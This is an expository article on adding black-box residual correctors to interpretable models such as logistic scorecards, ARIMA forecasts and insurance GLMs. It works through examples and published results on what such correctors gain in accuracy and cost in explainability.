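# Interpretable models with black-box residual correctors: how they work and what they cost in explainability

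## How a black-box corrector is added to an interpretable model

Some prediction models, called interpretable models, are simple enough to check by hand. A linear regression, for example, multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so anyone with the weights can redo the sum and see where a prediction came from. Neural networks and large collections of decision trees often predict better on complicated data, but they are called black boxes because their calculations have too many steps for anyone to usefully retrace.

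An additive hybrid uses one of each and adds their outputs. For a case with inputs x, its prediction is

f(x) = g(x) + r(x)

An analyst first fits an interpretable base model, g, then trains a black-box corrector, r, to predict g's residuals from the inputs. A residual is the observed outcome minus the base model's prediction. If a regression predicts a house price of 200 and the house sells for 215, the residual is 15, and the corrector is trained to estimate that 15. Every final prediction is the sum of g and r. The sum is usually more accurate than g alone, but it is harder to say how much g still explains once r is added.

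### What the two parts consist of

The base model is often a generalized linear model (GLM), which takes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it through a fixed function. If the function leaves the sum unchanged, the model is ordinary linear regression. With the exponential function, each coefficient becomes a multiplier, which suits prices and counts. Logistic regression uses a function that turns the sum into a probability. The sum is then the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A generalized additive model (GAM) is more flexible because it replaces each weight with a curve and adds the curves together. A risk can then fall with age up to forty and rise afterwards, and a person can still plot each curve.

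Neither form captures an interaction unless the analyst writes one in. An interaction occurs when the effect of one input depends on the value of another. For example, a drug may help only patients under sixty. *Neural Additive Experts* (Xiong, Sinha and Zhang, 2026) notes that the strictly additive form of GAMs gives clear attributions to each input but loses some accuracy. Correctors are used in large part to capture interactions that the analyst did not think to include.

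Boosted trees are a common choice of corrector for data in tables. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes/no questions and assigns one number to each final group. Boosting adds many small trees in sequence. *Can machine learning for quantum-gas experiments be explainable?* (2026) describes the procedure as starting from a simple baseline, then repeatedly finding what the current model still gets wrong and adding a small correction. Boosting first took a different form, the AdaBoost algorithm of 1995, which Schapire (2013) reviews in *Advances in Boosting*. AdaBoost trains a series of crude classifiers, gives more weight to the misclassified examples after each round, and takes a weighted vote at the end. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (1998), in *Additive Logistic Regression*, explained the vote's success in statistical terms, as an approximation to an additive model fitted by maximum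 likelihood.

An additive hybrid with boosted trees is ordinary boosting that starts from a regression instead of a constant. Standard software supports this. For example, the gradient-boosting classifier in scikit-learn, a Python library, has an "init" argument for the model that supplies the initial predictions.

The depth of the trees determines what they can add. A tree with a single split uses one input, so a sum of such trees is still a GAM, with one curve per input. Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) build on this by changing only one input's curve or one pair's joint effect at each boosting step, so the finished model can be separated into those curves and joint effects. Ordinary boosted trees split several times in a row and can combine any of the inputs, and a person cannot read a few hundred of them together.

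### Why keep the base model

Analysts often add a corrector, rather than train the black box directly on the outcome, because the regression is already in use and has been approved, even though they could skip it if they cared only about accuracy. In consumer lending, for example, logistic regression had become the default by the 1990s, partly because regulators accept scorecards in which each coefficient stands for a risk factor that an auditor can check (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026, *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*). A lender that adds a corrector keeps the scorecard and has to justify one new term.

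Data may also be too scarce for a full black box. Schapire describes a telephone help desk at AT&T that had to sort callers' requests into categories. The engineers needed recorded calls to train the classifier, but they could not collect real calls until the system was running, so they used an expert's hand-written rule that gave a rough probability for each category. They then trained the classifier to fit the calls collected so far while staying close to the expert's probabilities, with an adjustable number setting the relative importance of the two. The rule enters as a penalty rather than as a term in a sum, so this is not quite an additive hybrid, but the same reasoning applies. When a base model already captures the main pattern, a dataset too small to learn the whole pattern from scratch may still be enough to improve on the model. If the dataset is too small even for that, the corrector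 fits noise.

The corrector can also be switched off. Kanziga and colleagues multiply its output by a weight before adding it, and by their formula a weight of zero returns the scorecard's own probability. A lender could compare the corrected and uncorrected probabilities for the same applicant, or remove the correction if it works badly. Someone would have to set the weight to zero, though. In the version that the team tuned on East African survey data, the weight varies from person to person and never drops below 0.2, so some correction is always applied.

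### Two-stage and joint fitting

The corrector can be switched off most cleanly when the hybrid is fitted in two stages. The analyst fits the base model alone, freezes it, computes its residuals and trains the corrector on them. The second stage can't change the base model's coefficients, so switching the corrector off leaves exactly the model that was approved.

Joint fitting trains the regression and the corrector together against a single measure of error, so each can change the other. It can therefore find a regression that works well with the corrector, even if it isn't the best one to use alone. Because the coefficients are fitted for use with the corrector, the regression may predict worse without it than a regression fitted by itself. Joint fitting also raises a problem of identifiability, since many splits between the two parts may fit the data equally well. The section on semi-structured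 networks discusses this problem.

Kanziga and colleagues ran one small test of how much joint fitting improves accuracy. They alternated between the parts, updating the logistic regression with the trees held fixed and then refitting the trees to the new residuals. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Two-stage fitting reached 0.8691, and the alternating scheme reached 0.8697 but took about four times as much computing time. This is weak evidence against joint fitting, because the procedure stopped as soon as a round improved validation AUC by less than 0.001, a threshold larger than the whole gain, and the tree step minimized squared error on the residuals instead of the joint loss. The team concludes only that this particular scheme brought no detectable benefit.

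### Which scale to correct

The correction can be added directly to a numerical prediction, such as a price, but for a yes/no outcome the analyst has to decide what to add it to.

Kanziga and colleagues work on the probability scale. If the scorecard gives a borrower a 0.3 chance of default, the residual is 0.7 when the borrower defaults and −0.3 when the borrower repays. The trees estimate this residual, and the hybrid adds the weighted estimate to the scorecard's probability. The sum can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. For example, a correction of +0.10 to a probability of 0.95 gives 1.05, which the formula clips to 1, even though the borrower is not certain to default. Clipping does not make the probabilities accurate, so the team recalibrates them in a separate step.

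The alternative is to add the correction to the log-odds and convert to a probability at the end. XGBoost's *Intercept*, a documentation page for a widely used boosted-tree library, explains how to do this with a setting named "base_margin". The user supplies the base model's output b(x), the library trains trees F(x) on top of it, and for a logistic model the prediction is

probability = σ(b(x) + F(x))

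where σ is the logistic function. No correction can push this outside 0 and 1. A correction of +0.5 moves a probability of 0.50 to 0.62, but moves 0.95 only to 0.97. In both cases it multiplies the odds by about 1.65. The page warns users to pass in the base model's output before its conversion to a probability, and the mistake is an easy one to make: a probability of 0.95 entered by accident would count as log-odds of 0.95, which corresponds to a probability of 0.72.

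The residual y − p is also the negative gradient of the logistic loss with respect to the log-odds, so boosting starts by fitting trees to the same numbers whether their output is added to the log-odds or to the probability. The choice affects explanation because a reader can compare the correction directly with the coefficients only if both are in log-odds. A correction added to the probability is in percentage points, while the coefficients still act on log-odds.

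*AMBIT* (2025) corrects a physical model of travel flows by adding the output of boosted trees to log(1 + flow), so that a correction scales the flow up or down instead of shifting it by a fixed number of trips. The formula keeps predictions above −1, although the paper describes it as keeping them non-negative. A large enough negative correction to a small flow would therefore still need a floor at zero.

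### A worked example

In this example, two inputs, x1 and x2, are each 0 or 1, and the four combinations are equally common. The outcome is 10 when both are 0, 12 when only x1 is 1, 13 when only x2 is 1, and 21 when both are 1.

Least squares, the usual way to fit a regression, finds the coefficients that minimize the total squared error. Outcomes average 16.5 when x1 is 1 and 11.5 when it is 0, so x1 gets a coefficient of 5. For x2, the averages are 17 and 11, so its coefficient is 6. An intercept of 8.5 makes the predictions average 14, the same as the outcomes. The base model is therefore 8.5 + 5·x1 + 6·x2.

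| x1 | x2 | Outcome | Base model | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 8.5 | +1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 12 | 13.5 | −1.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 13 | 14.5 | −1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 21 | 19.5 | +1.5 |

This looks like a good model. The squared distances of the outcomes from their average add up to 70 and the squared residuals add up to 9, so the regression explains 61/70, or 87%, of the variance.

A corrector tree with only one split does not help here. Among the cases with x1 = 1, the residuals are −1.5 and +1.5, which average zero. The same happens for every other single split, because least squares has already removed whatever either yes/no input can explain on its own. A tree-growing program that requires the first split to reduce the error would therefore stop without finding a correction. A tree of depth two splits on x1 and then on x2. Its four groups fit the residuals exactly, so the hybrid makes no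 errors.

But the coefficients still describe only the base model, not the hybrid that makes the predictions. The coefficient of x1 is 5, yet x1 doesn't raise the outcome by 5 for anyone. When x2 is 0, it raises the outcome by 2, from 10 to 12, and when x2 is 1, it raises the outcome by 8, from 13 to 21. The 5 is the average of these two effects.

### Three questions about explainability

Someone who asks whether a hybrid like this is still interpretable may want to know how large the correction is, whether the base coefficients describe the whole model, or whether anyone can explain a particular decision, and these questions can have different answers.

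The correction in the example is small. It never changes a prediction by more than 1.5, and it accounts for the remaining 13% of the variance. Researchers measure the corrector's share in several ways, which the sections on tabular prediction, credit scoring and image classification describe.

However, the size of the corrections is a poor guide to whether the coefficients are accurate. Suppose the corrector ignored x1 and x2 and used only a third input, which moved predictions up or down by 10. The corrections would outweigh the base model's output, but x1 would still add exactly 5 for everybody. A coefficient becomes inaccurate when the corrector also uses the same input, which can happen even if the corrections are small.

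In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents invent regression models that would predict well and also print a text description from which a language model could work out their behaviour. Two of these models leave their correctors out of the description. HingeEBM fits a regression made of straight-line pieces, trains an EBM on the residuals if enough variance is left over, and predicts with the sum of the two outputs, but it prints a single linear equation taken from the regression alone. RidgeRFResid prints a linear regression but adds 0.6 times the output of a hundred trees that it does not print. In a demonstration where one input had a true slope of 0.3 below zero and 1.5 above it, HingeEBM printed a single slope of 1.54. A reader relying on this equation would overstate the input's effect about fivefold for negative values.

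HingeEBM still did well on the readability test. A language model given only its printout passed 71% of 157 held-out tests, compared with 69% for an ordinary linear regression, which has no hidden part. The tests use synthetic data, on which the printed equation is probably close enough most of the time, so a high score shows that the printout is easy to use but is poor evidence that it is complete.

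Suppose an office acts on any case that scores 20 or more. For the case with both inputs equal to 1, the base model gives 19.5 and the hybrid gives 21, so the office acts only because of the added 1.5 points, which no coefficient accounts for. These points are easy to explain if they come from a four-leaf tree, because one can say that the two inputs together add more than their separate effects, but no such explanation is available for four hundred trees.

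The usual substitute is SHAP, a method applied after training that divides a single black-box prediction among its inputs. It reveals the inputs one at a time, records how the expected output changes at each step, and averages the changes over all possible orders. In the same case, revealing that x1 is 1 first leaves the corrector's expected output unchanged, and then revealing that x2 is 1 raises it by 1.5. In the opposite order, the increase comes when x1 is revealed, so each input's average contribution is 0.75. Adding the regression's own contributions, measured from the average case, gives 3.25 for x1 and 3.75 for x2, which together make up the difference between the average prediction of 14 and this prediction of 21.

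The sums are exact, but they don't show how the result would change if an input changed. The case would lose 8 if x1 changed to 0, which can't be inferred from 3.25. Kanziga and colleagues point out that SHAP values can also shift noticeably with small changes in the data or the sampling. They apply SHAP only to the corrector and explain the scorecard's part with its own coefficients, which at least limits the approximate explanation to the part that needs one.

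### Routing hybrids

A routing hybrid instead sends each case to either an interpretable model or a black box, never both. Wang and Lin (2019), in *Hybrid Predictive Model*, build one version from a linear score with two thresholds. The model predicts yes when the score is at or above the upper threshold and no when it is at or below the lower one, and the black box decides everything in between. Another version uses short if-then rules and sends the cases that no rule covers to the black box.

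Wang and Lin define transparency as the share of cases that the interpretable model handles. On census data, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, two rules covered 71.6% of people. The whole system was right 85.0% of the time, against 85.6% for the black box alone. On a survey about juvenile delinquency, two rules covered 80.0% of respondents at 90.6% accuracy, and the black box alone reached 90.4%. That test set held about 800 people, so the apparent gain is only one or two people. The result still suggests that simple rules could handle most cases without a visible loss of accuracy.

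A transparency of 80% and a base model that explains 87% of the variance describe different kinds of explanation. In the routing hybrid, four people in five get a complete explanation, the rule that decided their case, and the fifth gets none from the interpretable part. In the additive example, the coefficients give only a partial explanation of every case. An office that owes each person a reason may prefer the routing design, but it would have to defend giving reasons to some people and not others.

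The predictions alone don't determine either figure. Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, define a routing hybrid as a simple model, a complex model and a region of the input space where the simple model applies. They define transparency as the probability that a case falls in that region. They draw four hybrids that give identical answers everywhere but have different regions. Additive hybrids can also give identical answers with different base models. For example, a base model of 10 + 2·x1 + 3·x2, with a corrector that adds 6 only when both inputs are 1, also reproduces all four outcomes in the worked example exactly, but its coefficient for x1 is 2 instead of 5.

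## Time-series forecasting: ARIMA corrected by a neural network

By the early 2000s, forecasters were adding a small neural network's correction to forecasts from ARIMA, a linear model that predicts a series from its own past. For example, *Predicting Bed Demand in a Hospital using Neural Networks and ARIMA models* (Joy and Jones, 2005) used this method to predict how many emergency beds a South London hospital would need. Residuals in a time series come in order, so the network can use earlier residuals to predict the next one.

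### How ARIMA works

ARIMA stands for autoregressive integrated moving average. The autoregressive part is a weighted sum of the last p values of the series. The moving-average part is a weighted sum of the last q errors, so a surprise last month can affect this month's forecast directly. Büyükşahin and Ertekin (2018), in *Improving forecasting accuracy of time series data*, write the two together as

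y_t = α1·y_{t−1} + … + αp·y_{t−p} + ε_t − θ1·ε_{t−1} − … − θq·ε_{t−q}

where y is the series and ε is the random error in each period. Nobody knows the current error in advance, so the forecast sets ε_t to zero.

The equation assumes that the series is stationary, meaning that its average and its relation to its own past stay the same over time. Sales that grow every year are not stationary, so the analyst models the change from each period to the next, repeats this differencing if necessary, and adds the predicted changes back to the last known value. This is the "integrated" part of ARIMA. The analyst chooses p and q with the help of correlations between the series and its earlier values, and software then estimates the coefficients.

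A simple ARIMA model of a monthly series, measured as distance from its average, might have one coefficient, α1 = 0.8. Each month keeps 80% of the previous month's distance, so about half of a shock remains after three months (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Forecasters call this persistence, and it is one of the main things people read from an ARIMA model.

### Zhang's procedure

G. Peter Zhang's hybrid of 2003 treats a series as the sum of a linear part and a nonlinear part. The analyst fits ARIMA to get a forecast L̂_t for each past period, and subtracts it from the observed value to get the residual r_t = y_t − L̂_t. A neural network then learns to predict each residual from the ones before it, and the final forecast adds the two outputs:

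ŷ_t = L̂_t + f(r_{t−1}, r_{t−2}, …)

This is two-stage fitting. Suppose the series with α1 = 0.8 stood at 10 two months ago and at 18 last month. ARIMA predicted 8 for last month, so the residual was 10, and it predicts 14.4 for this month. If the network has learned that large jumps partly reverse, it might output −3, making the hybrid's forecast 11.4.

A well-fitted ARIMA model leaves residuals that are uncorrelated with one another but may still be predictable. For example, a positive residual might usually follow two residuals of the same sign, and a negative one might follow two of opposite signs. Last month's residual alone then doesn't help predict this month's, because the two cases cancel out, as they did for the single-split trees in the earlier worked example. A network that uses the last two months' residuals together can find the pattern.

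Zhang reported that the hybrid beat both of its parts on three standard series: the yearly number of sunspots from 1700 to 1987, the number of lynx trapped each year in a district of northern Canada from 1821 to 1934, and the weekly exchange rate between the pound and the dollar from 1980 to 1993. The last two are in logarithms. Büyükşahin and Ertekin later ran the same method on these series and averaged the results over 50 runs, because a network's result depends on its random starting weights. The table gives the mean squared error of one-step-ahead forecasts.

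| Series | Periods tested | ARIMA | Network alone | Hybrid | Hybrid compared with ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunspots | 67 years | 307.0 | 353.1 | 289.3 | 6% lower |
| Lynx | 14 years | 0.0231 | 0.0241 | 0.0173 | 25% lower |
| Pound/dollar (×10⁻⁵) | 52 weeks | 3.53 | 3.47 | 3.45 | 2% lower |

The largest gain is the least certain because it comes from only 14 test years. On the exchange rate, the hybrid has almost no advantage, and the network alone has a slightly lower mean absolute error. The base model for that series is a random walk, which predicts that next week's rate will equal this week's. It has no coefficients, so the hybrid gives readers very little to interpret.

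### The additivity objection

Taskaya-Temizel and Casey (2005), in *A Comparative Study of Autoregressive Neural Network Hybrids*, objected that the linear and nonlinear parts of a series may not add (they might multiply, for instance) and that the residuals may contain no pattern for a network to find. *Probabilistic AutoRegressive Neural Networks for Accurate Long-range Forecasting* (2022) repeats both objections and warns that accuracy could drop substantially where the assumptions fail.

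Any forecast can be written as ARIMA's output plus a remainder, so addition alone restricts the model little. The larger restriction is that Zhang's network takes only past residuals as inputs. Suppose the true value should be 10% above ARIMA's forecast. The correction is then 10 when ARIMA predicts 100 and 50 when it predicts 500, but the network does not directly receive ARIMA's forecast. Taking logarithms first solves this particular problem because it turns the 10% increase into a constant addition.

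Khashei and Bijari's hybrid solves it differently, by giving the network the original data and ARIMA's forecast as well as the residuals. In Büyükşahin and Ertekin's tests, this reduced the squared error from 289 to 205 on sunspots and from 3.45 to 3.11 on the exchange rate, with almost no change on lynx. But the network now produces the whole forecast and uses ARIMA's forecast only as an input, so the hybrid is no longer a readable model plus a correction. A network with the same inputs could be trained to predict only the residual, which would keep the final forecast as the sum of ARIMA's forecast and a correction.

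Taskaya-Temizel and Casey tested whether hybrids do better, using nine monthly series on American retail sales and industrial production and holding back the last 12 months of each. Their base model was a plain autoregression on differenced data. For the corrector, they tried 256 network designs, each from 30 random starts. They report that a single model beat the hybrid on five series, two of them by very little. Their average errors show only four such series, plus a near-tie on furniture sales, where the average error was 173.03 for the hybrid and 173.10 for the network alone.

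Compared with autoregression alone, the hybrid reduced the error on six series, by 11% on bookstore sales and by less than 4% on the other five. It increased the error by 32% on the general retail series. These figures may overstate the hybrid's accuracy, since the two researchers seem to have chosen the network design with the lowest error on the test months.

The retail result looks like overfitting. The chosen network used 28 past residuals and two hidden units, which requires about 60 weights, but the 120-month series left only about 56 training examples after accounting for the held-back months and the lags. Taskaya-Temizel and Casey also plotted predicted residuals against actual ones and found that predicting zero every month, which is the same as having no corrector, would have been closer. This supports the objection that residuals may contain no usable pattern. It provides little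 evidence about additivity, because they did not try a multiplicative hybrid.

A weak base model can also make a corrector look better than it is. In an earlier study by Zhang and Qi, ARIMA had an error of 100.7 on hardware-store sales, and their hybrid cut it to 49.2. Taskaya-Temizel and Casey got an error of 25.8 from autoregression alone. A better linear model could have achieved most of the earlier corrector's gain without reducing explainability.

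Some larger gains in this literature are hard to believe. Büyükşahin and Ertekin also split each series into several smoother waves, forecast each wave and add up the forecasts. This step cuts even plain ARIMA's squared error on the exchange rate by 90%. They describe splitting the original series before forecasting. If that series included the test weeks, the waves at each date would already contain information about later weeks, which would explain the improvement.

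### Smyl's M4 model

The best-known success for a forecasting hybrid came in the 2018 M4 competition, which Slawek Smyl, then at Uber, won with a hybrid model. Entrants forecast 100,000 series. *The M4 Competition*, the organizers' account, reports that the hybrid's average percentage error was close to 10% lower than that of the benchmark, Comb, which averages three simple exponential-smoothing forecasts. Purely machine-learning entries did worse than standard statistical methods, according to Uber's *M4 Forecasting Competition*.

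Exponential smoothing keeps a running estimate of a series' level and moves it part of the way towards each new value. Smyl (2020), in *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks*, gives this formula for seasonal data:

l_t = α·y_t/s_t + (1 − α)·l_{t−1}

Here l is the level, s is the seasonal factor and α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the level follows the data. A second formula updates the seasonal factors. The forecast is then

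ŷ = exp(network output) × level × seasonal factor

If the level is 100, December usually runs 20% above it, and the network contributes a factor of 1.05, the December forecast is 126. The three parts add in logarithms, but the network does not correct the residuals of a finished model. Smyl removed the linear trend from the usual smoothing formulas and left it to the network, so setting the network's output to zero would give a flat forecast with a seasonal pattern, not the forecast of a standard smoothing model.

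Training also adjusts the smoothing parameters and the network's weights together to reduce forecast error. Each series has its own smoothing coefficients and starting seasonal factors, while many series share the network's weights. Smyl had to penalize levels that fluctuated too much. With a smooth level, the network learned the trend instead of spurious seasonal patterns, and Smyl thinks the entry might not have won without the penalty. The penalty improved accuracy and also made the level easier to interpret.

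It is hard to say how much of the 10% comes from combining a readable model with a network, because the entry also learned across thousands of series and averaged many forecasts. Averaging clearly helped other entrants, as 12 of the 17 most accurate methods in M4 were combinations of mostly statistical forecasts.

### Current forecasting models

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because hybrids have to compete with pretrained forecasting models. These large networks are trained on many series and can forecast a new one without being fitted to it. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) tests five of them on simulated data. Google's TimesFM-3 beat the Comb benchmark in all 29 comparisons where the difference was statistically significant.

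ARIMA on its own did much better than Comb. An automatic version had the best average rank on seasonal series and was the most accurate method in eight scenarios, more than any other model. Chronos-2, another recent pretrained model, was significantly more accurate than ARIMA in ten comparisons and significantly less accurate in ten. Some of the simulated series came from linear processes, which suit ARIMA, so it may do less well on real data. *Time Series Foundation Models for Process Model Forecasting* (2025) used real data about business processes and found that most pretrained models, without any fitting, clearly beat its benchmarks. It reported errors 22% to 30% lower for TimesFM-2.5.

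None of these figures compares a pretrained model with ARIMA plus a residual network. The hybrid's older results against ARIMA can't substitute for that comparison, because they come from different series and the hybrid sometimes did worse than ARIMA.

Residual correction is still used, but the model being corrected is often a pretrained network. *Learning the Context of Errors* (2026) corrects five pretrained models without changing them. Across four sets of electricity-transformer readings, average error fell by about 12%, 13% and 4% on three and rose slightly on the fourth. The paper also tests exponential smoothing and ridge regression, a form of linear regression, as correctors. Both are readable models, so a person could inspect how the correction was calculated, but not how the pretrained model produced the original forecast.

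*RACE* (2026) bases its corrections on the residuals from similar past cases and uses a gate with a fixed threshold to control them. Such a gate is a sensible response to the retail failure of 2005, where it would have been best to make no correction.

### What a reader can still learn from the hybrid

In Zhang's hybrid, ARIMA's coefficients no longer give the persistence of the forecast. The residuals come from the same series as ARIMA's own inputs, so the corrector always overlaps with the base model. If last month's value had been one unit higher, ARIMA's forecast would rise by 0.8 in the earlier example. But last month's residual would also have been one unit higher, and this changes the network's output:

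effect of last month's value = 0.8 + slope of the network's output

If the slope is −0.3, the total effect is 0.5, and a shock loses half its effect after one month instead of three. The slope can also differ between large and small surprises, so persistence in the hybrid can't be summarized by a single number.

The seasonal pattern can also be split between the two parts. Taskaya-Temizel and Casey concluded from the long lags in three of their best networks that autoregression had not removed all the longer cycles from those series. If they are right, a chart of the autoregressive part would show only some of the cycle, and the rest would be inside the network. But one of the three networks was for the retail series, where it made the forecasts worse, so it may have been using the long lags to fit noise.

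Smyl's model has a level and seasonal factors that a person can plot, but the trend comes from the network. After the competition, Smyl found that the smoothing coefficients were still changing late in training, and that giving them a faster learning rate noticeably improved the daily and weekly forecasts. Some of the winning entry's coefficients therefore partly reflect when training stopped. Each forecast was an average over several training runs and several stages of each run, so a single series had dozens of slightly different levels and seasonal patterns.

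A user of Zhang's hybrid can plot the correction for each month, and can drop the network if the corrected forecasts are no more accurate than ARIMA's. But the plot doesn't explain why the network lowered a particular forecast by 3. The correction is also less useful for forecasts further ahead, because future residuals don't exist yet and the network has to work from zeros or its own earlier predictions. The tests of Zhang's method described above all use only one-step-ahead forecasts.

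*Feature to Dynamics* (2026) uses measured features of a series to choose a compact autoregressive formula, which makes the whole forecast without a separate correction. A reader can recompute the forecast from the formula, and its coefficients give the actual persistence, although it may be harder to follow why those coefficients were chosen.

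## Insurance pricing: a generalized linear model corrected by a neural network

Forecasters read ARIMA's coefficients to understand a series, but in motor insurance the base model's coefficients also determine prices. Most insurers set prices with a generalized linear model (GLM), and the best-known way to correct one is the Combined Actuarial Neural Network (CANN). Wüthrich and Merz (2018) proposed it in *Yes, We CANN!*, a short editorial meant to persuade actuaries to use neural networks.

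### The factor table

An insurer has to set a premium before it knows what a policy will cost. It usually estimates the frequency of claims and their average size separately, then multiplies the two to get the expected cost. Most of the evidence below is about frequency, because every policy has a claim count but only a few have claims whose size can be measured.

A frequency GLM uses the exponential function, so its weighted sum becomes a product:

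expected claims per year = exp(β0 + β1·x1 + β2·x2 + …) = e^β0 × e^(β1·x1) × e^(β2·x2) × …

Insurers often sort drivers and cars into groups, so that each x is 1 if the policy belongs to a group and 0 if it does not. Each exponentiated coefficient is then a multiplier that the insurer can print in a table. For one policy, the relevant rows might look like this:

| Factor | Group | Coefficient | Multiplier |
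|---|---|---|---|
| Base frequency | all policies | −2.996 | 0.05 |
| Driver's age | under 26 | 0.470 | 1.60 |
| Area | city | 0.223 | 1.25 |
| Engine | small | −0.223 | 0.80 |

The expected frequency is 0.05 × 1.60 × 1.25 × 0.80 = 0.08, or eight claims a year per hundred such policies. Anyone can check the calculation, and the insurer can defend or change one multiplier at a time.

Havrylenko and Heger (2023), in *Detection of interacting variables for generalized linear models via neural networks*, give another reason to keep the GLM. Insurers prefer to improve their current model gradually because they do not want large changes to the tariffs of their existing business. But actuaries look for missing interactions mainly by inspecting charts, which depends on their judgement and is slow when 50 inputs form 1,225 pairs.

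### How the network corrects the GLM

Wüthrich and Merz add the network's output to the GLM's weighted sum, inside the exponential:

expected claims = exp(β·x + network(x))

This equals the GLM's frequency multiplied by e^network(x), so the correction acts like one extra multiplier, calculated separately for each policy.

The analyst first fits the GLM by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the coefficients that make the observed claims most probable. The analyst then sets the network's last layer of weights to zero, so the network outputs zero for every policy and the combined model starts with exactly the GLM's predictions. Training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error.

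Nobody gives the network a list of residuals, but it learns from them anyway. With the usual error measure for claim counts, the slope of the total error with respect to each last-layer weight is, at the start,

2 × sum over policies of (GLM's prediction − observed claims) × (output of the neuron that the weight belongs to)

A weight therefore moves away from zero only if the GLM's residuals are related to what its neuron computes.

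There are three ways to treat the coefficients β. Freezing them gives two-stage fitting, which needs only the GLM's predictions. Havrylenko and Heger point out that this can be done by multiplying each policy's time on cover by the GLM's predicted frequency, then training an ordinary claim-count network on the result. Joint fitting retrains β along with the network, and the multipliers then lose their original meaning, for reasons explained in the section on semi-structured networks. The third option keeps the fitted coefficients but multiplies them all by a trainable number α between 0 and 1. Wüthrich and Merz call α a credibility weight, after the actuarial term for how far to trust an estimate. With α = 0.9, the young driver's multiplier of 1.60 shrinks to 1.53.

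Suppose the coefficients are frozen and the network outputs 0.14 for the policy in the table. The hybrid's frequency is exp(−2.526 + 0.14) = 0.092, which is 15% higher than the GLM's. If an average claim costs €2,000, the expected cost rises from €160 to €184. The extra €24 comes from the network, and no factor in the table explains it.

The printed multipliers can also misstate the effect of changing an input, as the coefficients did in the first worked example. If the same driver moves out of the city and the network's output falls from 0.14 to −0.05, the GLM's predicted frequency drops to 0.064 and the hybrid's to 0.061. For this driver, living in the city multiplied the hybrid's prediction by 1.51, although the table gives 1.25.

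### What deviance measures

Actuaries usually compare frequency models by their Poisson deviance. For a policy with y claims and a prediction of μ, it is

deviance = 2 × [y·ln(y/μ) − (y − μ)]

where the first term counts as zero if there were no claims. Analysts average this over all policies, and lower is better.

In the example, raising the prediction from 0.08 to 0.092 increases the deviance from 0.160 to 0.184 if the driver has no claim and reduces it from 3.21 to 2.96 if the driver has one. The reduction is about ten times as large as the increase, but most years have no claim. On average, the correction lowers the deviance if the true claim frequency for such policies is above about 0.086.

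Deviance stays high even for an excellent model, because nobody can predict which careful drivers will have accidents. Wüthrich (2019) noted in the talk *Yes, we CANN!* that at a claim frequency of about 5%, a model that knew every policy's true frequency would still have a deviance of about 0.303. A 1% or 2% reduction in deviance can therefore be a fair part of the achievable improvement.

### Accuracy on motor insurance data

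Wüthrich tested the method on a public French data set of 678,013 motor policies. On policies held back from training, predicting the same frequency for everyone gave a deviance of 0.3386. The GLM, with 48 parameters, reduced this to 0.3215, and the CANN, with 792 more parameters, reduced it to 0.3157. The network's further reduction was about a third as large as the GLM's.

Holvoet, Antonio and Henckaerts (2025), in *Neural networks for insurance pricing with frequency and severity data*, ran a broader benchmark on motor policies from four countries. They split each data set into six parts and tested on each part in turn, training every network three times to even out the effect of random starting weights. Their "fixed" CANN adds the network's output to the logarithm of the GLM's prediction, as above. The "flexible" CANN also learns a constant and a weight for each of these two terms. They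 built a third hybrid in which the network corrects boosted trees instead of a GLM. The table shows the average frequency deviance over the six parts. The tree hybrid shown is the flexible version.

| Data | GLM | Boosted trees | Network alone | CANN, fixed | CANN, flexible | Trees + network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0.3745 | 0.3740 | 0.3755 | 0.3746 | 0.3730 | 0.3726 |
| Belgium | 0.5319 | 0.5300 | 0.5327 | 0.5316 | 0.5294 | 0.5288 |
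| France | 0.2443 | 0.2407 | 0.2407 | 0.2439 | 0.2421 | 0.2394 |
| Norway | 0.2701 | 0.2701 | 0.2718 | 0.2701 | 0.2701 | 0.2701 |

The fixed CANN, which leaves the factor table unchanged, lowers the GLM's deviance by only 0.2% in France and less than 0.1% in Belgium. The flexible CANN lowers it by 0.9% in France, 0.5% in Belgium and 0.4% in Australia. For Belgium and Australia, a significance test on one of the six parts showed no significant difference between the fixed CANN and the GLM, but the flexible CANN was significantly better.

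It is not obvious why the flexible version should perform better. The fixed network receives the same inputs and could in principle learn to rescale the GLM's predictions, so the extra weights probably help more by making training easier than by making the model more expressive. They also change the tariff. For example, a weight of 1.1 on the GLM's part would turn a multiplier of 1.60 into 1.68. Because the same weight applies to every coefficient, an insurer could print a new table, but it would differ from the approved one.

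A corrector can add little when the GLM already captures nearly everything in the data. This is apparently the case for the Norwegian data, which have only four inputs, all categorical, and Holvoet and colleagues conclude that the GLM is sufficient there. Predictions of claim size were also hard to improve. No model was consistently best, and on the Belgian claim sizes the significance test favoured the other models over both GLM-based CANNs.

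The most accurate frequency model overall combines boosted trees with a neural network and has no readable part. Someone who only wants accuracy would choose it over a CANN built on a GLM, at least on the French data, where boosted trees alone already beat the flexible CANN.

On the French data, the CANN's gain over its GLM varied considerably between studies. It was 1.8% in Wüthrich's test, between 0.2% and 0.9% in the benchmark, and 3.0% in a test by Havrylenko and Heger described below. The deviances are not comparable across studies, because the studies used different rows and splits. Even within the benchmark, the same kind of GLM had a deviance of 0.219 on one part of the French data and 0.276 on another. Differences between the GLMs may explain part of the variation in gains. Holvoet and colleagues first fitted a GAM and used its curves to choose the groups for their GLM, which may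 have left less for the network to correct. Similarly, a better linear model removed most of the gain in the hardware-store forecasts.

### Matching total claims

Over the data used to fit a frequency GLM, total predicted claims equal total observed claims, which matters to insurers. The totals match because the slope of the deviance with respect to the intercept is twice the sum of predicted minus observed claims, and this slope is zero at the best fit. For the same reason, the totals also match within every group that has its own coefficient, such as city drivers or cars with small engines.

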